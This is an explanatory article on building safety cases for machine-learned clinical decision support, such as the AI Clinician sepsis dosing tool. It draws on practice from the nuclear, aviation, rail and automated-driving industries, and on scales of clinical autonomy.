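# Safety cases for machine-learned clinical decision support at different levels of autonomy

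## What a safety case is and why learned clinical tools need one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. British engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. Health care adopted the practice later, mostly for devices and software, and now has to apply it to learned clinical tools, which is harder. These tools are decision-support software whose outputs come from a model trained on data rather than from hand-written rules.

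The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, shows the difficulty. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that current dosing probably harms some patients, and they developed the system to find better doses.

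### Claims, argument and evidence

Evidence is what people have found out about a system: hazard analyses, test results, trials, design documents. The argument connects that material to claims, which are statements that can be true or false and that the authors of the safety case have to support. A large claim, such as "this tool is acceptably safe on this ward", rests on smaller ones, and the smallest rest directly on evidence. For the AI Clinician, one branch might read:

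- Claim: the tool does not make it more likely that low blood pressure goes untreated.
- Context: adults with sepsis in one intensive care unit, where a doctor decides every dose.
- Argument: the tool could do this harm by recommending no vasopressor and little or no fluid when pressure is low, so it is enough to show that it does so no more often than doctors do.
- Evidence: a count of both, over the records of past patients whose pressure was low.

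Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) made a count of this kind in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The four lines let readers see two possible weaknesses that they would have to think of themselves if they had only a table of results. The past patients may not resemble the ones in this unit, and doctors may have left some low pressures alone on purpose. Festor and colleagues concede that their records probably still included some dying patients, which would make the doctors look less safe than they were.

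Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, compare the safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, where authors explain their results and admit the limits. They find that medical device regulation often lacks this kind of explanation. More than a thousand device standards exist, many of them about a single type of hazard, such as electrical hazards, and a manufacturer can comply with the relevant ones without explaining how the evidence as a whole shows that the device is safe.

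Safety cases also get long. In the petrochemical industry they often run to several hundred pages, according to Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, and prose of that length can bury its own logic. Many authors therefore draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company, publishes the definition. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) has six core elements:

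| Element | Shape | What it holds | Sepsis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The tool does not make untreated low blood pressure more likely |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower goals support the goal above them | Argue over each way a recommendation could leave low pressure untreated |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Report comparing the tool's recommendations with doctors' recorded decisions |
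| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes the meaning of a claim | Adults with sepsis in intensive care; a doctor decides every dose |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsupported on purpose | Blood pressure readings reach the tool promptly |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the author thinks a claim or strategy acceptable | Doctors' current practice is a fair baseline, since no agreed best dose exists |

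Two kinds of arrow join the elements. An arrow with a solid head points from a goal to whatever supports it, and one with a hollow head points to context, assumptions and justifications. The rules forbid loops, so no goal can support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal means that the author has not developed that line of argument.

Drawing an argument in GSN lets a critic point to the weak spot, but as SCSC notes, it does not establish that the argument is true. One of the standard's examples pairs a strategy of eliminating every hazard with the assumption that engineers have identified all the credible ones. A reviewer who doubts that assumption can see which part of the argument depends on it.

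### Hazard, risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes hazard from risk in *ALARP "at a glance"*. A hazard is something that can cause adverse effects, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause those effects, together with a measure of how bad they are. In clinical work, a hazard is a situation that could lead to patient harm, such as untreated low blood pressure. Stating the risk means saying how often that leads to organ failure or death, and in which patients.

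Safeguards lower a risk but seldom remove it. The risk left once all safeguards are in place is the residual risk, and "acceptably safe" is a judgement about that risk. British practice uses a legal test to make this judgement. The operator must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal decision, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could decline a safety measure only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

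ALARP is stricter than a standard cost-benefit analysis, which rejects a safety measure once it costs more than the harm it prevents is worth. Under ALARP the operator must still adopt the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit, and the greater the initial risk, the greater the disproportion must be before the operator may refuse. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not. Most decisions fall between these extremes and need judgement. HSE also accepts that harm will sometimes occur even where the risk is ALARP.

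Sujan and colleagues describe three regions of risk in current practice. Some risks are so great that society will not let the system operate, and others are so small that they need no further action. ALARP applies to the risks in between, which are tolerable only if reducing them further is impracticable or grossly costly.

Health care has no settled threshold for "acceptably safe" like the one an oil platform operator can take from its industry. Sujan and colleagues found that teams in the National Health Service (NHS) largely decide for themselves which risks to address and how far to reduce them. The researchers also doubt that a health system on a fixed budget could strictly apply the principle of reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A team writing a clinical safety case therefore has to state and defend its own threshold.

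### Where the practice came from

Accidents drove most of the early adoption of safety cases. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, and the UK nuclear industry took up safety cases under the revised Act of 1965. The offshore oil industry followed after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The railways adopted them in 1994, after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, as privatisation was splitting responsibility for safety among many companies.

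Regulators were also changing how they worked. A prescriptive regulator lists which risks to control and how, which Sujan and Habli think works well for established technology. But the lists draw on past experience and go out of date when technology changes quickly. A goal-based regulator states what the operator must achieve and leaves the method open, so the operator has to explain in a safety case why the chosen method is good enough. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, wanted the safety case primarily to assure operators that they had been thorough, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator.

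The US Food and Drug Administration received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, and then recommended safety cases to the pumps' makers. England has had standards for health software since 2009, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, and they require a clinical safety case from both the manufacturer and the hospital or clinic that deploys the software.

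Nobody has shown that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them, and they note that aircraft certification doesn't require them, though accident rates there are extremely low. Industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed better than leaving it implicit. That is a modest reason, but it is stronger for learned tools than for most, because so much of the reasoning about them would otherwise stay hidden.

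### What changes when a tool learns from data

How a model learns determines what anyone can check it against. In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs of skin lesions with their diagnoses, and then test it on examples that were not used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total of future rewards. The original reward for the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system, was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if the patient had died. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the developers divided the records of 17,083 patients into four-hour blocks and sorted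 each block into one of 750 patient states. For each block, the system suggests a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor in septic shock.

*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) explains why safety evidence is harder to collect for such a system. Doctors have no gold standard for dosing in sepsis, and their aims can conflict, since a large volume of fluid may help the heart now and damage the kidneys later. The model cannot try out doses on patients, and no simulator is faithful enough to replace them, so it has to learn from doctors' past decisions. A dose's effects also appear at different times. Blood pressure can respond at once and the kidneys over hours or days, while the patient's final outcome may be weeks away. Testers therefore have no reference answer for judging whether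 a single recommended dose is right.

There is also no full specification. Engineers can define the functions of an infusion pump or a pacemaker tightly and then check that the software performs them. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that nobody can do this for the AI Clinician, because developers and clinicians only partly understand its intended function, good treatment of sepsis. The developers could specify only a limited set of vital signs and laboratory results. Fluid that a patient loses through the skin and breath leaves no electronic record, for instance, so the tool, working exactly as built, might recommend more fluid for a patient whom any clinician at the bedside can see is waterlogged. The underlying model is also built to consider only the patient's current state, so it could recommend an abrupt change in vasopressor dose that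 goes against usual practice.

Because a learned tool has no specification, its safety case has to rest much more heavily on the data. The AI Clinician learned from intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Habli and colleagues note that best practice in sepsis has since been moving away from fluid and towards vasopressors. A policy learned from old records can only be as good as the comparisons those records allow, and a reviewer cannot assess those comparisons by reading the code.

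Performance can also change between sites, even when the model stays the same. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in health care, summarises an assessment of whether the AI Clinician could move from intensive care to emergency departments. The assessment covered missing data, the timing of measurements, uncertainty about the diagnosis and variation in treatment. Late diagnosis of sepsis and wide differences in treatment limited the tool's usefulness in emergency departments. A safety case for a learned tool therefore needs an explicit operating scope that states the patients, tasks, data and conditions for which the case holds.

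Even within that scope, a safety case can become outdated, because clinicians change how they work once a tool is in use, and their new habits may undo the case's assumptions about them. Habli and colleagues conclude that a safety case written once, before deployment, is not enough for these systems, and that people have to keep revising it based on what happens in practice. Engineers already have methods for assuring the machine-learning component, such as AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method from the University of York, but a safety case also needs an argument covering the clinician and the hospital.

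### Autonomy and readiness

The safety case for a tool that only advises must cover the doctor as well as the tool, because leaving the final decision to the doctor does not guarantee safety. Habli and colleagues show that the tool adds little if doctors work out their own answer every time, and that doctors who accept its advice blindly will not catch its errors.

In 2021, Festor and colleagues reported that they were developing a safety case for the AI Clinician in which the evidence and arguments would vary with the intended level of autonomy and the readiness of the clinical environment. Their autonomy scale runs from 0 (no AI) to 4 (the tool acts with no human backup). Readiness means whether a particular hospital or clinic has the data, staff, procedures and monitoring that the safety case assumes. They described this work in progress in one sentence at the end of a short paper and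 did not say how the evidence should vary. Their 2022 study produced evidence about the model itself and left field testing for later.

The safety argument for a hazard such as untreated low blood pressure depends on how much the tool does by itself and where it is used. While the tool only advises, part of the argument can rest on a doctor who notices the falling pressure and ignores a bad recommendation. That requires evidence about doctors, because they may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other information should have led to its rejection. If the tool changes the infusion itself and a doctor is merely on call, the argument can no longer rest on the doctor in this way. It then needs tests showing that the tool detects patients it cannot handle and calls for help in time. The argument also depends on the hospital as much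 as on the software. Some claims that are justified in a unit with continuous blood pressure monitoring and a doctor always at hand are not justified in a unit with hourly readings and one doctor covering two wards at night.

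## What nuclear, aviation, rail and automated driving practice offers

Other industries have had to decide how far a safety argument may rely on a person stepping in, and whether approval of a machine in one place counts in another. They share no single method that a hospital could copy. Sujan and colleagues' review of six British industries found that the nuclear regulator publishes detailed principles on what a safety case should contain, while people in the car industry still disagree about whether a safety case is a store of documents or an argument about risk. Several of the techniques that engineers in these industries rely on carry over to a learned clinical tool, usually with changes.

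### Nuclear power: independent layers and limits on credit

Reactor designers use several layers of protection to prevent a fault from releasing radiation, so that each can work if the ones before it fail. This is called defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency lists five levels: design that prevents faults, control systems that catch them early, safety systems for foreseen accidents, measures to limit a severe accident, and emergency plans for people living nearby. The layers give full protection only if they fail independently. Two systems that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together once in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but close to once in 100 if nearly all their failures come from a shared sensor.

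A team could describe similar layers for the sepsis tool. Training steers the model away from leaving low blood pressure untreated, a hand-written rule blocks any recommendation to withhold vasopressors when the pressure is below a set level, a doctor reviews the dose, and a bedside alarm calls a nurse if the pressure falls. But if the pressure sensor reads too high, the model, the rule and the alarm will all act on the wrong value, and the doctor probably will too. The doctor's review is also less independent of the tool if the doctor sees the recommendation before forming a view. The safety case therefore has to state what each layer depends on, and claim extra protection only where those dependencies differ.

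Nuclear assessors also limit how much protection a designer may claim from any one layer. In Britain, designers generally cannot rely on operators to act in the first 30 minutes after a fault, so automatic systems have to keep the plant safe during that time. International standards suggest claiming no better than about one failure in 10,000 demands for a single software-based system, however carefully its developers built it. At the Sizewell B power station, software runs the primary reactor protection system, and a second system without software backs it up.

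Such limits guard against estimates that look more certain than they are. Sujan (2018), in *Safety Management in High-Risk Industries*, gives the example of a radically new automatic braking system for trains that engineers have tested only in a laboratory. They can estimate its probability of failure, but the estimate does not show how little they know about the system.

Hospitals can adopt the nuclear practice of limiting how much credit a safety case gives to human action, but not the nuclear figures themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool makes a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 times. If doctors catch 99 in 100 of these, one recommendation in 100,000 does harm. If they catch half, one in 2,000 does. This fifty-fold difference comes entirely from the assumption about doctors, so the safety case should give them no more credit than measurements support. It should give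 no credit for a doctor who cannot reach the bedside, understand the problem and act before the patient comes to harm.

The amount of test data limits how reliable a safety case can claim the model is. Testers who see no failures in *n* independent cases can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Komorowski and colleagues developed the AI Clinician on 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on 79,073 more from a separate database. Even if those test admissions had been independent trials with no failures, the strongest claim at that confidence level would be a failure rate below about one in 26,000. The actual evidence supports a weaker claim because the tool treated none of those patients, and the researchers had to use records of doctors' past decisions to estimate how its doses would have turned out.

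For important safety software, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects two separate kinds of evidence. The developer has to show good practice at every stage of production, from specification to commissioning. People independent of the supplier then examine and test the finished software, preferably by different methods. For a learned tool, the production record would cover where the data came from, how the developers chose the reward and what they tested. Since nobody can write a full specification of good sepsis treatment, that record is weaker evidence than it would be for reactor software, and the safety case has to rely more on the independent check. A hospital could ask that people with no stake in the final, frozen model test it on patients from sites that took no part in development.

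British nuclear operators also re-examine the whole safety case at least every ten years, against current standards and the actual condition of the plant. That interval suits an industry that, as Sujan and colleagues note, changes slowly, but it is far too long for a tool like the AI Clinician, whose training records already predate changes in sepsis practice. A clinical team could carry out the same full re-examination more often, and also whenever a new treatment guideline or type of monitor comes into use.

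### Aviation: effort in proportion to severity

Airliners do not need safety cases, so what aviation offers comes from its certification rules. Engineers first ask how bad it would be if a function failed. The answer determines how rare the failure must be and how much work the developers of the software have to do. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels:

| Worst effect of a failure | Guide to tolerable frequency | Software level | Objectives to meet |
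|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | Once in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: much higher crew workload, possible injuries | Once in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly higher crew workload | Once in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must demonstrate, for example that the tests cover every requirement. Someone other than the developer has to confirm 30 of the 71 objectives at level A and two of the 26 at level D.

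Hospitals could grade their effort in the same way and ask for much less evidence about a tool that reminds staff to repeat a blood test than about one that recommends noradrenaline. But the severity of a clinical failure depends heavily on the patient. A missed dose of vasopressor may hardly matter to one patient and kill another, so the team should grade the failure by the most vulnerable patient within the operating scope. Tests on patient records also cannot show that failures are as rare as the lowest frequencies in the table. Even 79,073 admissions without a failure would be far too few to support a claim of one in 10 million.

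Many DO-178C objectives involve tracing code back to written requirements. That works for an autopilot but reveals little about a model whose behaviour is learned from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore drafting separate specifications for trustworthy AI.

### EASA's levels of AI application

EASA sorts AI applications by what the human still has to do. At level 1 the system assists a person by presenting information (1A) or helping them choose what to do (1B). At level 2 the person and the system work as a team. At level 2A the system carries out agreed tasks towards the person's goal, while at level 2B the two share a goal and can redivide the work as the situation changes. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the human user may be at a remote site or absent.

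EASA slides mark objectives as applying from level 1 upwards or from level 2 upwards, so a more autonomous system keeps the earlier duties and gains new ones. A level 1 developer must describe the users, tasks and operating conditions, control the training data, test the model and give users the explanations they need. A level 2 developer must also show that the person and the system can divide tasks, share an understanding of the situation and communicate well enough for the person to take over. EASA's guidance for these two levels also has chapters on reducing the remaining safety risk and on the competence of the organisations involved.

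None of this is settled law. EASA's first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, deals with levels 1 and 2 and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to each part of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still working towards those requirements. That month, EASA (2026) also briefed Asian and Pacific regulators on its approach, including NPA 2025-07 and a proposed third issue of its guidance.

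EASA's plan for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on the second issue of the guidance. Only the proposed third issue covers reinforcement learning and level 3. A sepsis tool like the AI Clinician learned by reinforcement learning and might one day act alone, and for both features there is only exploratory guidance, even in aviation.

A clinical team can now borrow the rule that duties accumulate with each level and apply it to the clinical scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. A hospital that lets the tool adjust an infusion would keep all the evidence from the advisory stage and add evidence about handover. But EASA's levels describe the application and its user's role, so two hospitals could use the same tool at the same level with very different staffing.

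### ETOPS: approving the aircraft and the airline separately

Airlines faced a similar problem with twin-engine aircraft over oceans. A 1953 US rule required these aircraft to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, at one-engine speed. As engines became more reliable, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed diversions of up to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, under rules for extended twin-engine operations (ETOPS).

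An airline needs two approvals to fly such routes. One covers the aircraft type and its engines, and depends on factors such as how often the engines shut down in flight and how long the cargo hold can contain a fire. The other covers the airline's maintenance, crew training and flight planning. Strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in the other.

Airlines and manufacturers earn longer diversion times with experience. Under the FAA's early guidance, an airline normally needed a year of service with the aircraft and engine before it could fly 120-minute routes, and another year at 120 minutes before it could move to 180. The engine shutdown rate across the worldwide fleet also had to stay below about one per 20,000 engine hours for 120 minutes, and one per 50,000 for 180. If the rate rises, the authority can shorten the permitted time.

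Regulators do not always agree on how much experience is enough. In 1995 the FAA let the new Boeing 777 enter service with a 180-minute diversion limit, based on an unusually heavy testing programme. European authorities allowed it 120 minutes and wanted a year of trouble-free service before extending the limit.

For the sepsis tool, the equivalent of diversion time is how long a patient can safely depend on it before a clinician takes over. The manufacturer's evidence would set the maximum time for any hospital. Each hospital would then have to justify its own time within that limit, based on its staffing, monitoring and record with the tool. A unit that has only used the tool with a doctor at the bedside would have no basis for letting it run unsupervised for an hour, even if another hospital had done so safely.

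Two features of ETOPS are hard to reproduce in hospitals. An engine shutdown is obvious and the crew will report it, whereas a harmful dose may leave no clear trace in a patient who was already likely to die. So hospitals would have to count events they can see, such as periods of untreated low blood pressure. Aviation authorities can also pool engine hours from many airlines, because an engine behaves much the same for all of them. A learned tool may perform differently at each site, so one hospital's experience supports another's safety case only as far as their patients, data and treatment habits match.

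### Rail: three layers of safety case

Railway signalling engineers divide the safety case itself. Under the European standard EN 50129, a generic product case covers a piece of equipment that many railways might use. A generic application case covers a standard way of using such equipment, and a specific application case covers one installation. For a clinical tool, the layers could correspond to the tool, the clinical pathway and the hospital:

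| Layer | Railway example | Clinical counterpart | Possible claim for the sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic product | A train detector | The tool | It withholds treatment for low pressure no more often than doctors do |
| Generic application | A standard design of level crossing | The clinical pathway | A doctor who reviews each dose has the time and information to reject a bad one |
| Specific application | The crossing on one particular road | The hospital | In this unit, pressure readings arrive within a minute and a doctor is always on duty |

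The layers work because each case passes conditions to the next. The maker of a train detector might state how far apart engineers must place the sensors and how often they must test them. Whoever writes the case for the crossing must show that the crossing meets those conditions, or pass them on to the railway that will run it. Similarly, the manufacturer of the sepsis tool could state that its claims hold only if blood pressure readings are less than a minute old. A hospital with hourly readings would then know that it could not rely on the manufacturer's case.

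*Safety Cases for Medical Devices and Health IT* (Sujan, Koornneef and colleagues, 2013) explains that the manufacturer cannot write the whole safety case because it has little control over how a hospital uses a device. The manufacturer also usually doesn't know whether training and maintenance match its assumptions, or which other systems the hospital will connect. IEC 80001-1, a 2010 international standard for medical devices on computer networks, therefore gives the healthcare provider the final decision on whether the risk is acceptable, and requires manufacturers to supply the information the provider needs. British defence organisations similarly separate safety cases for equipment from wider cases for its operation.

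The middle layer has no obvious owner in healthcare. English standards already require a safety case from the manufacturer and another from the deploying organisation, but unless someone writes the middle layer for all hospitals, each one that adopts the tool would have to work out alone how a doctor should review its recommendations. A professional society or a group of hospitals could do this. Someone would also have to check that the layers fit together. Sujan and colleagues describe how, on Britain's privatised railways, the company that controlled the track reviewed and approved the train operators' safety cases. They report that critics said this only restored the cohesion that privatisation had broken up, but a hospital that buys tools from many suppliers faces the same fragmentation.

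### Automated driving: stating where the system may work

Developers of automated cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which they have designed the system to work. These may include road type, speed, weather, light and traffic. One system might work only on motorways, in daylight, below 60 kilometres an hour. The developer also has to decide what happens when the car reaches the limits of this domain. In some cars the driver must take over when the system signals. More automated cars have to reach a safer condition by themselves, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

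The value of a safety claim depends on the conditions stated with it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a research system that drives using camera images and instructions in everyday language. Its top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the attached context limits this to a simulator in which the system senses through a camera and vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. The supporting argument covers nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and addresses whether the system would reject a dangerous instruction in each. None of the nine concerns rain or darkness. A list of manoeuvres does not define the conditions in which a system will operate, and a reader who missed the context could mistake a claim about a simulator for one about real roads.

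The operating scope of a clinical tool should be just as explicit, and as far as possible the tool or the staff should be able to check whether each patient falls within it. "Adults with sepsis" is a poor boundary by itself, because doctors often recognise sepsis late and disagree about who has it. A better scope would add how recent the latest blood pressure reading must be, which measurements must be present, which other drugs exclude the patient and who must be on duty. It also has to specify what happens when a patient leaves the scope during treatment. For example, if an arterial line fails, the tool can stop giving advice and display the reason to the doctor.

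### What has to change for healthcare

Engineers in other industries can often make a system safe by halting it, for example by stopping a train at a red signal, shutting down a reactor or pulling an automated car over to the roadside. A tool that controls a vasopressor infusion has no equivalent, because stopping the drug can kill the patient and holding the last dose is safe only for a while. The patient is also in danger before the tool acts, whereas a train passenger would mostly have been safe at home. A patient with septic shock may die even with good treatment and will probably die without it. The safety case therefore has to compare the tool with the care that patients would otherwise receive, and count the harm from withholding useful advice as well as the harm from giving bad advice.

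Patients also differ more than aircraft of the same type. Two people with the same blood pressure may need different treatment because one has a failing heart, and they may accept different risks. Sujan notes the suggestion that patients and professionals may negotiate risk in healthcare. An average failure rate can hide a group for whom the tool is dangerous, so claims have to hold for the groups within the operating scope as well as overall.

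Sujan and colleagues judge safety management in healthcare to be less mature than in the older safety-critical industries. It is still largely reactive, and English regulators have overlapping responsibilities and different methods. Sujan and Habli cite an Australian report that sets out five conditions for a successful safety case regime: an established framework for managing hazards, a legal duty to make the case to a regulator, a competent and independent regulator, workforce involvement, and a general duty of care on the operator. They conclude that most health systems do not meet these conditions.

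*How can health care organisations make and justify decisions about risk reduction?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2017) describes a team in a hospital kidney unit that found 99 risks in the care of its surgical patients and chose to work on the six that ranked highest. The team based that choice on its time, its resources and what it could control. It had no guidance on what level of risk was acceptable or how much to spend on reducing risk.

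These are reasons to adapt the method, and people in healthcare seem willing to try. The same researchers interviewed 21 people from five industries, then took their findings to 20 healthcare managers, clinicians and policy staff. In the final survey, 83% agreed that organisations should write safety cases even if no regulator demands them. Only 58% wanted regulators to demand them, short of the two-thirds the researchers counted as consensus. Half wanted ALARP as a regulatory requirement, while 83% preferred a notion of acceptable risk made for healthcare. The evidence is thin because the participants were mostly enthusiasts for patient safety, none represented patients, and every percentage is a multiple of one-twelfth, which suggests that only 12 people answered.

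Sujan and colleagues propose that hospitals should first use a safety case to set out their risks, and only later, if at all, to prove to a regulator that they are acceptably safe. This approach makes it easier for a hospital to admit a weakness, if regulators do not punish it for doing so, but does not give it the means to fix the weakness. Liberati, Martin and colleagues found in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (2023) that clinical teams often identify problems that front-line staff cannot solve.

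Smart infusion pumps, which check doses against a digital drug library, show how a hospital could begin. A national investigation in England found that the organisations it examined did not fully understand who would use the pumps or how the pumps would interact with other systems. Sujan and Habli suggest that a safety case for the pumps should treat the hospital's own drug library as part of the system, explain any departure from standard drug concentrations, and include plans for updating the library. Staff would audit the pump logs to see whether users override the limits more often than the hospital expected. For the sepsis tool, a hospital could similarly record how often it expects doctors to reject recommendations and investigate if the actual rate is much higher or lower.

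Sujan and Habli also want training for staff and regulators, criteria for acceptable risk that suit a fixed public budget, and research on whether safety cases improve outcomes. That research would be easier in healthcare than in aviation, because patients suffer harm often enough for researchers to measure whether a safety case made a difference, while aircraft losses are too rare.

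## Deciding how much the tool may do without a clinician

A safety case can rely on clinicians only where they can catch the tool's errors, so the team has to decide the level of autonomy before it writes most of the argument. The 2021 scale by Festor and colleagues has five levels, which differ in how the clinician and the tool reach a decision and in who is responsible for it.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who watches | Who bears responsibility | The sepsis tool at this level |
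|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no AI | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician | Doctors choose doses as they do now |
| 1: tool suggests | Clinician, who may ignore the tool | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician | The doctor can see a recommended dose |
| 2: tool decides under constant oversight | Tool, but a clinician has the final word | Tool, or staff on its instructions | A clinician, continuously | Clinician | The tool changes doses while a doctor keeps checking |
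| 3: tool decides, with human backup | Tool | Tool | Nobody continuously; the tool calls for help | The AI | The tool changes doses and alerts a doctor when it is uncertain |
| 4: tool decides, with no backup | Tool | Tool | Nobody | The AI | The tool changes doses and has no doctor to call |

Level 0 is ordinary care, the baseline for judging whether the tool improves anything. At level 1 the clinical team makes its own decision, need not look at the tool's recommendation, and could carry on if the tool broke down. If the tool chooses the dose while an expert continuously reviews its output, it is at level 2, even if a nurse sets the pump.

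At level 3, the tool must also recognise when its output may be wrong, and help must arrive within the time the treatment allows. Festor and colleagues give the example of ventilators that adapt to the patient and gradually withdraw breathing support by themselves. In 2021, they thought level 4 was unrealistic for drug dosing and questioned whether it would ever be desirable in healthcare.

For a tool at level 3 or 4, the team's safety case has to name the people or organisations responsible for the tool's decisions. It cannot assign that responsibility to the AI, because a court or a bereaved family cannot hold software to account.

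### Two other schemes

*AI technologies and their application in health care settings* (Magrabi, 2022) presents three classes of machine-learning device. Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney derived the classes from 49 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by February 2020. The researchers asked whether each device supplied information or a decision, and whether the clinician had to verify the output or could rely on it.

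- Assistive (23 devices): the clinician has to confirm what the device reports, such as an abnormal heart rhythm.
- Autonomous information (12 devices): the clinician can use the output, such as a measurement of lung volume, in making a decision.
- Autonomous decision (14 devices): the device supplies a decision that the clinician can act on directly, such as whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist.

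This scheme draws attention to information that clinicians accept without checking. On Festor and colleagues' scale, software that measures a lung and software that recommends a dose could both be at level 1, although a doctor is much less likely to repeat the measurement than to question the dose. But the three classes don't cover who monitors the device or whether anyone can intervene. They also describe intended rather than actual use, because the researchers worked from approval documents. The sample is a poor guide to a tool like the AI Clinician, since only one of the 49 devices recommended treatment.

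*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) proposes levels from 0, where the dentist does everything, to 5, where a system diagnoses and treats without real-time supervision. The main change comes at level 3, where a system starts to carry out tasks as well as inform the dentist. One example is a robot that guides implant surgery along a path the dentist has approved. Shujaat also asks developers to define a clinical operating domain, which covers the setting, patients, procedure, available imaging, contraindications and "reversibility window", roughly the time in which someone can still undo what the system did.

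The operating scope in a safety case covers most of that domain, but reversibility is a useful addition. The effect of noradrenaline fades within minutes when a nurse turns the infusion down, whereas nobody can quickly remove a litre of fluid. The sepsis tool recommends both, and the other two schemes would treat the recommendations alike. However, nobody has yet validated Shujaat's scheme or tested whether different assessors would give a device the same level.

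The level numbers also differ between schemes. A tool that acts under a clinician's supervision would be level 2 in Festor and colleagues' scheme and level 3 in Shujaat's, so a safety case that states a level has to name the scale.

The count of 49 devices is now old. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports 1,614 US authorisations up to June 2026, 335 of them in 2025, covering about 1,195 different devices. It sorts them by specialty, regulatory route and manufacturer, but not by autonomy, so the figures do not show whether devices that make decisions autonomously have become more common.

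Newer counts by autonomy cover narrower groups. Magrabi, Lyell and Coiera (2023), in *Automation in Contemporary Clinical Information Systems*, applied the three classes to 62 studies of AI in clinical settings from 2021 and 2022 and found that 65% of the systems were assistive. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that 86% of surgical robots cleared by the FDA are classified as leaving the surgeon in complete control, and 6% as performing a task under supervision. As these systems are classified, clinicians still make most of the decisions.

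### Assigning a level

A single product can work at several levels, so the team should list its functions and classify each one separately. In Shujaat's example of an implant system, the software that outlines the patient's anatomy only advises, while the robot that guides the drill acts. People who work in or build for intensive care also want different levels for different tasks. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) surveyed 19 data scientists and interviewed 61 intensive-care doctors and nurses. Both groups preferred full automation for monitoring patient data. About 90% of the data scientists wanted AI to help with prescribing, but with a human always involved. A sepsis product that tracks blood pressure and recommends doses combines monitoring with help in prescribing.

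For each function, the team then identifies the moment when an output takes effect, meaning when it first changes what happens to the patient. A pump may change speed, but a scan may also move down a queue, or a patient may go home. Three questions follow:

1. Does a clinician see the output before it takes effect?
2. Does that clinician have the information to check it?
3. Does the clinician have time to stop it?

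If the answer to all three is yes, and the clinician makes the decision, the function is at level 1. If the output takes effect first, but a clinician watches continuously and can check and stop it, the function is at level 2. If nobody is watching continuously, or the person watching cannot check the output, the function is at level 3 as long as someone who can check it will step in before the patient comes to harm. Usually that means the tool has to alert that person. If nobody will step in, the function is at level 4.

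A doctor using the sepsis tool can refuse more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it, but cannot tell whether a plausible recommendation is slightly too high, because there is no agreed best dose. The safety case can therefore rely on the doctor to catch gross errors, but needs another way to deal with small, repeated ones.

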